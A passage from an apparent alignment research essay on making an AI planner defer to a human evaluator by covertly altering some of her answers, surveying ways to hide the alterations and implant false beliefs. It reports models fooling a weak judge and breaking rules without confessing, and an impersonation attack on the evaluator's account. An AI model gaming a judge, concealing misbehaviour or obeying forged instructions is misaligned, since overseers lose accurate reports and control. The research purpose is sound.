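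Swapping also weakens the clue from the model's own confidence. Trainers can use the deputy's answer only where it differs from the proxy's, and people differ most on disputable questions. The proxy is probably less sure of those questions too, so swapped answers should fall on roughly the same kinds of query as genuine disagreements. Swapping requires many extra answers, however. If the deputy contradicts the proxy on 15% of queries, trainers need about 6,700 of her answers to get 1,000 usable ones.

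The deputy's answers still carry her own style and opinions, so if they appear only as alterations, the model can learn to recognise them. Trainers could instead ask the head librarian to answer again under other instructions, for instance as if the villages mattered most. The altered answers would then be in the head librarian's own style, but her reasons would mention villages more often than usual, and she might write less when arguing for something she doesn't believe.

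When the evaluator is a language model, it matters a great deal which model writes the substitute answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. The classifiers told GPT-4o from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 99.3% of the time, and the smallest from the largest of four Qwen2.5 models 83.4% of the time. When both sets of texts came from the same Llama model and differed only in the method of picking each next word, accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

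With equal numbers of each kind of text, no classifier's accuracy can exceed (1 + total variation distance) / 2. An accuracy of 99.3% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.986, and 59.6% implies at least 0.19. Another answer from the same model is much harder to detect than one from a different model, but it will usually contain the same verdict. To get a different verdict, trainers would have to change the instructions, and Sun, Yin and colleagues didn't test how detectable that change is.

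### Common rewriting

Trainers can also pass every answer, genuine or altered, through one language model that isn't told which is which. They might have it state the choice and the main reason in a plain sentence. The head librarian's answer becomes "Choose Sunday opening, because working people cannot visit during the week." The chatbot's becomes "Choose the van, because villagers lack access to books." This removes the chatbot's phrasing and any stray formatting from the program that inserted the answer.

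Rewriting genuine and altered answers with the same process can't, in principle, make the altered ones easier to recognise. Any detector that works on the rewritten answers would also work on the originals, since it could rewrite them first. The total variation distance between the genuine and altered distributions therefore falls or stays the same.

In practice, the distance may not shrink much. Sun, Yin and colleagues had another language model rewrite texts from five chatbots, then trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

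| Treatment | Accuracy at naming the author |
|---|---|
| None | About 97% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

These classifiers were trained on rewritten texts, as a model in the perturbation scheme would be, so they are a better guide to what that model could detect than the older detectors that paraphrasing defeated.

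Paraphrasing leaves so many differences between sources because they differ in content as well as wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) examined peer reviews from an AI conference, 21% of which were written by language models. The machine-written reviews put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research, and their scores were on average a full point higher. A chatbot that stands in for the librarian may likewise favour reasons she seldom gives, and an accurate paraphrase will keep those reasons.

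A summary removes more evidence of alteration because it keeps less of the answer. In the extreme case, the rewriter outputs only "van" or "Sundays", so only the verdict and its context can reveal the change. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) offers a little support for this. On Winogrande, whose answer options are single words, a Google model that saw the options without the question scored 49.8%, where guessing scores 50%. But a bare verdict omits the librarian's reasons, which could help the system with queries she hasn't answered.

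Rewriting can damage genuine answers as well. Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models consistently change a writer's meaning, even when asked only to revise an essay in line with a person's feedback. In their user study, heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. A rewriter that does the same might turn the librarian's "Sundays" into a remark that both options have merit. Trainers can prevent the worst of this by keeping the verdict in a separate field that the rewriter can't change. They also have to keep using the rewriter after training, or the model will first encounter the librarian's own prose in real use.

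### Surprise matching

A perfectly worded altered answer can still stand out if the model gave the opposite answer a high probability. Trainers can measure the probability the model gives each possible answer before it sees one, and choose alterations that are about as improbable as the evaluator's genuine disagreements.

The proxy gives the van answer a probability of 0.1, or a surprisal of 2.3 nats. An order to close the library and buy everyone an e-reader might have a probability of 0.0001, or 9.2 nats. If most of the librarian's genuine disagreements have a surprisal between 1 and 3 nats, trainers can use the van answer and should drop the e-reader answer.

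Across many queries, trainers would sort the answers into bands and discard alterations until the proportions agree. Suppose they start with 1,000 candidates:

| Probability that the proxy gave the answer | Share of genuine disagreements | Candidate alterations | Alterations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% to 20% | 30% | 150 | 25 |
| Below 5% | 10% | 800 | 8 |

Before matching, the distance between the two groups is 0.70 on this feature alone. Afterwards it is almost 0, but only 83 of the 1,000 candidates are left.

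The probabilities have to come from the model being trained, because people can misjudge what is plausible. Wu and colleagues concluded that each model has its own prior for how reliable a text is in each subject. GPT-4o rejected a drug dose ten times the correct one but accepted a speed-skating record ten times the one in the source. The source gave an impossible 49.45 seconds for 10,000 metres, so the "absurd" time was more believable.

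Matching altered answers to genuine ones on surprise doesn't match their wording, because two answers can be equally surprising overall and use quite different vocabularies. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to select machine-written endings that a classifier couldn't tell from real ones for *SWAG*, a benchmark in which models choose the right ending for a video caption. When they chose endings that fooled a classifier based on perplexity and length, classifiers that looked at the words could still tell them from real ones.

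Matching also gives the model little practice in deferring when it is sure of itself. Genuine disagreements are rare where the model is nearly certain, so matched alterations are rare there too. If the librarian later reverses a long-settled policy, she will be correcting the model in a kind of case that training rarely covered. Trainers could add some surprising alterations to cover such cases, but each one would make the altered answers easier to distinguish from genuine ones.

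### Adversarial filtering

Each design so far addresses differences that trainers have thought of. A discriminator, a model trained to tell two kinds of example apart, can find others. Generative adversarial networks, a method from 2014, train a discriminator to separate real examples from generated ones and a generator to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real.

Adversarial filtering leaves the generator as it is and selects from its output. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues built *SWAG* this way:

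1. They cut the final phrase from each caption and had a language model write 1,023 different endings.
2. They gave each caption a small set of these machine-written endings alongside the real one.
3. They split the captions at random, 80% to 20%, and trained a discriminator on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the smaller part, they looked for machine-written endings that the discriminator rated below the real one. For each caption they replaced two of these with unused endings that it rated higher.
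5. They made a new random split and repeated the process until the discriminator's accuracy stopped falling.

For the library, a language model would write a thousand answers in favour of the van, and the discriminator would compare them with the librarian's real answers. It would soon flag phrases like "the more impactful choice" as synthetic, but it might accept an answer like "Van. Nobody out there can get to us". The method can remove traces of style, odd reasons and unusual lengths without anyone having to list them, as long as the discriminator can detect them and the generator can sometimes avoid them.

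The discriminator for *SWAG* combined four simple classifiers, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered fewer than 60% correctly.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's BERT, released after *SWAG* was built, scored 86.7% on it after fine-tuning. BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the four endings without the caption, where guessing would score 25%. When the words of every ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%. The four simple classifiers could barely distinguish the machine-written endings from genuine ones, but BERT, a stronger model, could recognise most of them by their vocabulary alone.

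The researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the discriminator. The table shows BERT's accuracy at the point where more filtering no longer lowered it. Guessing would again give 25%.

| Source of the machine-written endings | BERT's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|
| The language model behind *SWAG*, for video captions | About 75% |
| GPT, an early OpenAI model, for video captions | Below 30% |
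| GPT, one-sentence endings for how-to articles | About 35% |
| GPT, two-sentence endings | About 40% |
| GPT, three-sentence endings | About 50% |

The older language model wrote too few endings that could pass for human, so even a better discriminator could not select enough good ones. The how-to articles also show that longer answers are harder to disguise.

The resulting benchmark, *HellaSwag*, was easy for people (95.6%) and hard for BERT (47.3%). Later models can often tell its machine-written endings from the genuine ones. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the questions, an average of 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose the right ending 92% of the time with the question and 70% without it. Since many of the unchanged choices were wrong, the models can't simply have memorised the answers.

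They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the roughly 10,000 public test questions. It found utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of them, including advice on improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings and 68.6% of the sets of three wrong endings. If errors occurred independently, about 32% of individual wrong endings would have one, so the contrast with right endings is smaller than it looks.

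Altered answers could be more convincing than these endings, because trainers who alter a librarian's answer want the most convincing versions and can keep them. A benchmark needs wrong endings that people reject, so its builders deleted the most convincing ones. Before they did this for the video captions in *HellaSwag*, people picked the real ending only 60% of the time.

### A discriminator that is too weak

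*SWAG* shows the main weakness of filtering. The bound on deference depends on the true distance between altered answers and genuine disagreements, which a discriminator weaker than the trained model can greatly underestimate.

The obvious choice of discriminator is a copy of the model in training, fine-tuned on answers that trainers have labelled as altered or genuine. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) supports this choice. In its experiments on 18 pretrained models, filtering hurt a model's performance disproportionately when the discriminator came from the same pretrained model. Filtering also favoured examples whose correct labels people disagree about, so filtered alterations might be concentrated in ambiguous queries and leave clear ones almost unaltered.

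The model also improves during training, so a copy from the first week may be too weak by the fourth. Trainers would have to make a new copy at intervals, filter again and replace the alterations it can recognise. To measure the result, they need a discriminator that wasn't used for filtering, since the surviving answers are the ones the old discriminator got wrong.

The closest recent method is that of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used a copy of the tested model to make simulated safety tests more realistic. Choosing among more drafts barely helped by itself. Most of the gain came from repeated criticism and revision, which also caused most of the drift from the tests' purpose. GPT-5.5 mentioned the purpose of the test in about 9% of its criticisms and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49%, and using Opus as the critic stopped most of the drift. With an evaluator's answer, trainers can guard against drift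 more simply by fixing the verdict as "van" and letting the critic change only the reason.

### Too few disagreements to match

Matching and filtering both need genuine disagreements for comparison, but these are scarce when the proxy is accurate. If a tenth of the answers in 10,000 episodes are altered, 9,000 are genuine. If the proxy agrees with 98% of those, 180 disagreements remain. At 99% agreement there are 90, and at 99.9% there are 9.

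Suppose a discriminator flags about half of the 180. The true rate could easily be 7 percentage points higher or lower, so trainers couldn't tell a distance of 0.05 from no distance at all. To estimate the rate to within 1 point, they would need about 9,600 disagreements, which at 98% agreement means 480,000 genuine answers. If the evaluator is one librarian, she would have to answer more than 100 queries a day for 13 years.

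The supply of disagreements also shrinks as trainers use it. After the model trains on the librarian's reasons for preferring the van, it may predict similar answers, so those answers would no longer be disagreements.

Trainers can ease the shortage of disagreements by matching different features against different sets of answers. The librarian's style, like the chef's, presumably doesn't depend on whether she agrees with the proxy, so they can match wording against all 9,000 of her answers and use the few disagreements only for matching surprise and subject. They can also hold back some answers from training, or ask her questions they expect the proxy to predict poorly. All of these methods assume that future disagreements will resemble past ones, so they help least when an evaluator has changed her mind about something new.

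### Deference and error detection

If these designs succeed, they create a problem familiar to developers of retrieval systems. The perturbation scheme rewards a model for following answers that the evaluator never gave, much as a retrieval system may base its answers on documents that are wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't blindly repeat what it reads. They cite news reports that Google's AI summaries had recommended putting glue on pizza, presumably because of a mistaken or satirical web page.

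Suppose a van dealer breaks into the head librarian's account and answers the query with "Van. The villages need it." The model has learned to follow plausible answers that contradict its guess, so it will plan for a van. To resist the dealer, the model would have to doubt the kind of answer that the trainers have taught it to accept. No change to the alterations removes this conflict, because a skilful intruder's answer and a genuine change of mind can be word for word the same.

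Matching alterations to genuine disagreements narrows the conflict. Trainers who alter answers crudely reward the model for following absurd ones, such as an order to close the library. Matched alterations rarely include absurd answers, so training is less likely to weaken any resistance the model already had to them.

A model can also follow an answer and report its doubt separately. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one from the accompanying passage and one from memory. In one training example, the passage says that Brazil borders Belarus and Romania, and the model must answer "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory.

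The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, gave the altered answer for 84.9% of altered passages, compared with 66.8% for a version trained only on unaltered passages. Asking for a second answer from memory made almost no difference to this score, since a version trained on the same data to give only one answer scored 85.0%. The two answers were identical for just 18.5% of the altered passages. The training data also included empty and irrelevant passages, for which the model had to call the question unanswerable. When these were left out of training, the two answers were identical 92.5% of the time, so the "memory" answer was usually copied from the passage.

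In the library example, the second answer would be "I expected Sundays." People can learn from it that the source and the proxy disagree, which they need to know if the dealer has used the keyboard. They can't learn from it whether the model classifies the answer as forged.

OpenAI has tested a broader form of reporting. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and has a field for uncertainties and conflicts. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, nothing the model admits there affects the reward for its main answer. A model in the perturbation scheme could therefore earn its full reward for planning the van and a separate one for stating that the choice surprised it.

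In one of OpenAI's experiments, the same weak judge graded both a model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, while the accuracy of its confessions rose to nearly 100%. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, eWEEK reports that models broke the rules and didn't confess in about 4.4% of cases on average. Those tests cover things the model did wrong, which don't include following a suspicious answer. Barak and colleagues found that models confess less reliably when they are confused than when they misbehave on purpose. A well-forged answer is more likely to cause confusion than deliberate misbehaviour.

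If trainers reward the model for correctly reporting which answers they altered, they give it labels from which it can learn to recognise alterations, and so undo the work of matching. They can safely reward it for accurately reporting what it expected, because every genuine disagreement produces the same kind of report as an altered answer.

People then have to act on the reports. At 98% agreement, there would be about 20 reports per 1,000 live queries, few enough for someone to phone the librarian about the important ones. During training, the model must not see her replies. If it learns that she said "Sundays" after all, it knows the answer was altered without having to detect the change itself.

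## Changing what the model knows, so that nothing looks wrong

An answer looks false to a model only if it contradicts something the model knows. Trainers could therefore change what the model knows instead of disguising the altered answers. If the librarian's answer says the villages have lost their bus, a model that knows nothing about the bus has no reason to doubt her.

Researchers have removed names from a model's training text, trained models on labels that have no fixed meaning, and taught models false facts. They mostly did this to make models answer from documents or to study models with particular beliefs, but each method could also hide an altered answer from the model.

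### Pretraining without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names with placeholders throughout the pretraining text, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in". A name keeps its placeholder within one document and gets a new one in the next, so the model can follow who did what in a text but can't learn lasting facts about anyone. When the model is in use, a program replaces the names in its input with placeholders and restores the names in its output.

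This would hide many swapped names completely. In the earlier passage about the First World War, for example, the versions with "Germany" and "Taiwan" could both reach the model as "Country1 fought Country2", so the total variation distance between them is 0. The model answers "Country2", and the program fills in whichever country the passage named.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. The two models in a pair had the same design and amount of training text, but only one was trained on text with placeholders. One pair with 1.7 billion parameters was tested on LAMA, a test of factual recall, with no passage to read. The model trained on ordinary text scored 27.3%, and the one trained with placeholders scored 2.1%.

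The placeholder model did better when it had evidence. In the table, each cell gives the ordinary model's figure first, then the placeholder model's. FEVER is a claim-checking test.

| Test | Score with passages supplied | Score with optional search | Questions searched | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 → 44.9 | 38.2 → 44.9 | 41% → 56% | 21.5% → 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 → 63.4 | 55.8 → 61.7 | 38% → 49% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
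| FEVER | 79.6 → 84.2 | 80.6 → 84.8 | 34% → 47% | 14.9% → 8.6% |

The findings on how often the model searched matter most for a model that has to decide whether to ask an evaluator. The placeholder model searched more often, but still didn't search on 44% of the Natural Questions. Lacking knowledge evidently isn't enough to make a model search. It is also unclear how the model scored 44.9 with so few searches, the same as when it always had passages, since a model that recalls almost nothing should lose accuracy when it doesn't look things up.

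Placeholders may also make some tests easier. If a passage mentions two people, a "who" question has only two likely answers, while an ordinary model might give any name it knows. Cohen and colleagues repeated five tests with the real names in the input. The FEVER score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 and the other four changed less, but none of the five requires the model to pick a name out of a passage.

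Replacing names with other random names of the same kind during pretraining helped much less, giving a score of 38.1 on Natural Questions. Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the placeholders, which remove facts about named things but preserve the relations between those things within a text.

The removal is incomplete. The program that finds names missed about 13% of them in a sample of 50 documents, and it left dates and numbers alone by design. A description such as "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country" can also identify someone without a name. The method also works best when applied from the start of pretraining. When Cohen and colleagues applied it to a model that had already learned from ordinary text, average recall fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, compared with 2.9% for a model that had seen placeholders throughout. Their longest training runs used 20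 billion tokens, and they leave open whether the effect would hold at trillions.

None of this shows that a placeholder model would follow a false answer. In one test, Cohen and colleagues added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the evidence, and the placeholder model scored 82.6, compared with 78.5 for the ordinary model. It did better partly by resisting false text, but the perturbation scheme works only if the model acts on such text.

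The model's ignorance about the evaluator would also help the scheme by making the proxy less accurate. If the proxy matched only 60% of genuine answers instead of 98%, the conditional policy with a reliable tell would lose about 0.33 in training instead of 0.021, so trainers would hardly need to alter any answers. But the model would learn about the evaluator during training unless the evaluator's answers kept changing.

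### Labels with no fixed meaning

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, trained models on answers that do keep changing. A prompt in their style might contain four labelled examples and a fifth text to label:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | foo |
| I walked out after ten minutes. | bar |
| The best meal I've had this year. | foo |
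| Cold soup and rude staff. | bar |
| I would go back tomorrow. | ? |

If the labels were "positive" and "negative", a model could ignore the examples and label the last text from what it already knows. When the labels are "foo" and "bar" and there are no instructions, it has to work out from the examples that "foo" means praise. Memorising this wouldn't help, because in the next prompt praise might be "bar" or "4817", or the task might be to sort questions by topic. The model therefore has to work out the mapping from its context every time.

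Wei and colleagues trained the models with labels from a set of about 30,000 and tested them with different ones. On new tasks without instructions or meaningful labels, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 63.6% for the version of Google's Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, and from 50.5% to 60.3% for the version with 62 billion. Guessing would score 42.4%. The smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, also improved on these tasks but lost 6.3 points on tasks with ordinary instructions and labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that symbol tuning may have overridden some of this version's earlier knowledge.

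They also tested flipped labels, which are closer to an evaluator's altered answers because they contradict what the model expects. In the example above, the prompt would label praise "negative" and complaints "positive". Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept using the normal meanings. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5 to 34.0 points, although it had included no flipped labels. On average, the models still did no better than guessing. Practice with arbitrary labels had made them rely less on the normal meanings, but it hadn't taught them to follow labels that contradict those meanings.

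Later work also suggests that prompts alone are not enough. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models can't adopt flipped labels from examples in a prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports much better results on reversed yes-or-no answers when training combines fine-tuning with examples in the prompt.

Part of the difficulty may be that a label comes without an explanation. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches them to follow requests. The tuned models followed terse false statements less often than the untuned ones, but both followed coherent false passages 88% to 100% of the time. A model may therefore follow a librarian who gives her reasons more readily than one who writes only "van".

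Trainers could adapt symbol tuning by inventing a new evaluator for each episode, with preferences drawn at random. One might care most about quiet, and the next about using as few vehicles as possible. The model couldn't have learned their preferences beforehand, so it would have to read their answers. But a real librarian's views are fairly stable and often predictable, like ordinary labels. The results with flipped labels suggest that practice on invented evaluators would make the model rely less on its guesses about her, but wouldn't ensure that it followed her answers when they contradicted a confident guess.

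### Whether the habit lasts

Several experiments with small networks have examined when a model reads answers from its context and when it memorises them. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave networks eight labelled handwritten characters, then another character to label. In most of their experiments each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the label or, if the character had already appeared in the sequence, copy it.

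The networks copied more when characters recurred within a sequence and when there were many rare characters. They also copied more when each character had several possible labels and the experimenters picked one at random for each sequence. This random labeling is a milder form of the changing labels in symbol tuning.

When some characters were much more common than others, a single network could both memorise labels for the most common characters and read labels for unfamiliar ones from the context. A model that treated an evaluator this way would consult her on unusual questions but rely on memory for routine ones, even after she had changed her mind about them.

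Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier work. Every sequence contained the correct label, so copying it always gave the right answer. The networks learned to copy, then gradually stopped and relied on memorised labels instead, while their performance in training kept improving. Deeper networks stopped copying at a similar rate. A penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation) seemed to keep the networks copying.

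This counts against the sceptic's argument that training will settle on copying because copying is simple. Prolonged training replaced copying here even though it was simple, carried no penalty and was always correct.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning could be mistaken for consulting the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a two-layer network came to check which labels were in the context and choose the one it had memorised for the character. When the experimenters swapped the two labels in a sequence, the network followed the swap for part of training, but by the end it always gave the memorised label. A planning system that worked the same way would read "Sundays" and "van" in the librarian's note, then choose whichever she used to prefer.

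Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues also made copying last by using the same image in the context and in the question, instead of two people's drawings of the same character. This made the right label easier to find in the context. By analogy, an answer to the exact query might sustain deference better than a general statement of the evaluator's views.

*Dual Process Learning* (2024) describes a decline in copying, similar to the one seen with handwritten characters, in language models that had to work out whether words were nouns or adjectives. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall of copying with a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a stored prediction and one based on the context. The conditional policy has the same structure, with the proxy as the stored prediction. The paper also reports that fine-tuning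 a large language model on different collections of prompts can produce similar behaviour.

In the experiments where copying faded, the model could also get the right answer from memory. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) points out that a network can't memorise the answers if every sequence has its own rule for assigning labels, because there are far too many rules. Symbol tuning should therefore keep the model reading labels from the context for as long as the tuning continues. This behaviour might fade if later training returned to stable labels, but none of these experiments tested a symbol-tuned model after such training.

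The perturbation scheme lies between these cases. The librarian's genuine answers are stable enough for the model to memorise, but unlike the networks with fixed labels, the model has a reason to keep reading the answers, because some are altered unpredictably. It loses that reason if the trainers stop altering answers but continue training.

### Planting facts that support the answer

Trainers could also teach the model false facts that fit the altered answer. Suppose the altered answer is "Van. The villages have had nothing since the bus stopped", but the model knows that the bus still runs. The trainers could first teach it that the bus has stopped.

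In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model accepts false facts planted by synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, a language model described a world in which it was true, then wrote thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers fine-tuned the tested model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

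One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested such beliefs in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model wrote code for a smart oven, or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its training had included a falsehood and asked what it really believed. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns.
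- **Internal activity.** They compared the model's activations on planted falsehoods with its activations on true statements.

The fine-tuned model used most of the planted facts in related tasks and defended them when challenged, except for some of the most absurd ones. When the researchers put a false fact in the prompt instead, the model used it but often abandoned it under pressure. Planting a false fact by fine-tuning would therefore hide an altered answer better than stating that fact beside the answer.

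The researchers compared internal activity using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as whether the statement the network has just read is true. They trained one kind of probe on ordinary true and false statements. These probes classified most planted falsehoods as true and the facts those falsehoods replaced as false. But they did the same for falsehoods given in a prompt, which the model abandoned easily, so passing this test doesn't show that the model firmly believes a falsehood.

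A stricter test looked for any difference between planted falsehoods and truths. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test also included 20 true facts that they hadn't planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, so a probe could succeed only if the difference held across topics.

| Kind of planted falsehood | Example | Result of the stricter test |
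|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Probes missed all of them |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Probes could generally detect them |
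| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Probes could generally detect them |

Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may believe an implanted fact even if probes can detect it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of this. But any detectable difference could help a model recognise altered episodes, whether or not it reflects disbelief. A local bus closure is probably more like the Indonesian example than the inverse cube law, so it should be among the harder facts to detect.

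Planting the fact creates another problem because it also changes the proxy. A system that believes the bus has stopped may predict that the librarian will choose the van, and the altered answer would then match its guess. Trainers would need facts that make the altered answer believable but don't lead the system to predict it.

### One model that accepts any fact

Planting facts by fine-tuning is also impractical for thousands of altered answers, because each set of facts needs its own training run. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact in tags before each document. They tested the model on new false facts and counted how often it acted on them without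 mentioning where they came from. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's activations into words while it answered, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model's activations yielded many of these words when it dealt with a false fact, while the trained model's yielded about as few as they did for true facts. The belief was still weaker than one planted by separate fine-tuning, and the model gave it up more often when a user objected. They tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, and expect that more capable models may notice the conflict with what they know.

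If the tags appeared only in episodes where the evaluator's answer had been altered, the model could use them to detect the change. Sutradhar and Roger faced a similar risk and put true facts in the tags of some training documents, so that the tags didn't signal a falsehood. Trainers could likewise give the model true background facts in the same tags whenever they left the evaluator's answer unchanged.

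In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact without ever mentioning the tags. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tags without strengthening its belief in the fact. The perturbation scheme carries the same risk because it also rewards only behaviour.

### Facts about the world and views about what is good

These methods mostly change a model's factual beliefs, but an evaluator of values is useful for her judgements. Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what is good or right.

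Trainers might do better to plant a false belief about the evaluator. If they taught the system that the head librarian prefers vans, it would predict "van", and her real answer, "Sundays", would contradict its guess. This would create a genuine disagreement without altering her answer, so the answer could contain no sign of tampering. But the system might instead learn to recognise guesses based on planted beliefs, and follow her only in those cases. It would also correct its belief after seeing a few of her answers, so the trainers would have to keep planting new ones. None of the experiments above tested this.

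Removing the system's knowledge of people would be harder. Cohen and colleagues' placeholder model kept its general knowledge and scored higher than the ordinary model on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning (46.0% against 42.5%). Placeholders would hide anything the librarian had published under her own name, but to predict "Sundays. Working people can't get here in the week", the system needs only the general knowledge that many people work on weekdays and that libraries are for readers.

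The model needs the same knowledge to plan a library budget. If developers removed what it knows about jobs, buses and what people enjoy, it would propose bad plans, and the librarian would have only bad plans to choose from. A system that understands people well enough to draw up good plans can also predict many of their judgements about those plans. Developers can withhold information about a particular evaluator, but removing the model's knowledge of people in general would make it much less useful.

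They can still make the evaluator less predictable by changing who answers. Suppose two librarians disagree on 30% of queries, and a random draw decides which of them answers each one. Even if the system knows exactly how each librarian would answer, it can predict only 85% of the answers if it doesn't know who will give them. Always guessing would then lose 15% of the reward, even with no altered answers. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the answers were altered, the loss was 11.8%.

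That pressure exists only where the librarians disagree. On the other 70% of queries, guessing earns the full reward, and the system can learn to consult the librarians only on questions people disagree about. If both librarians later changed their minds about something they had always agreed on, the system might not consult them about it.
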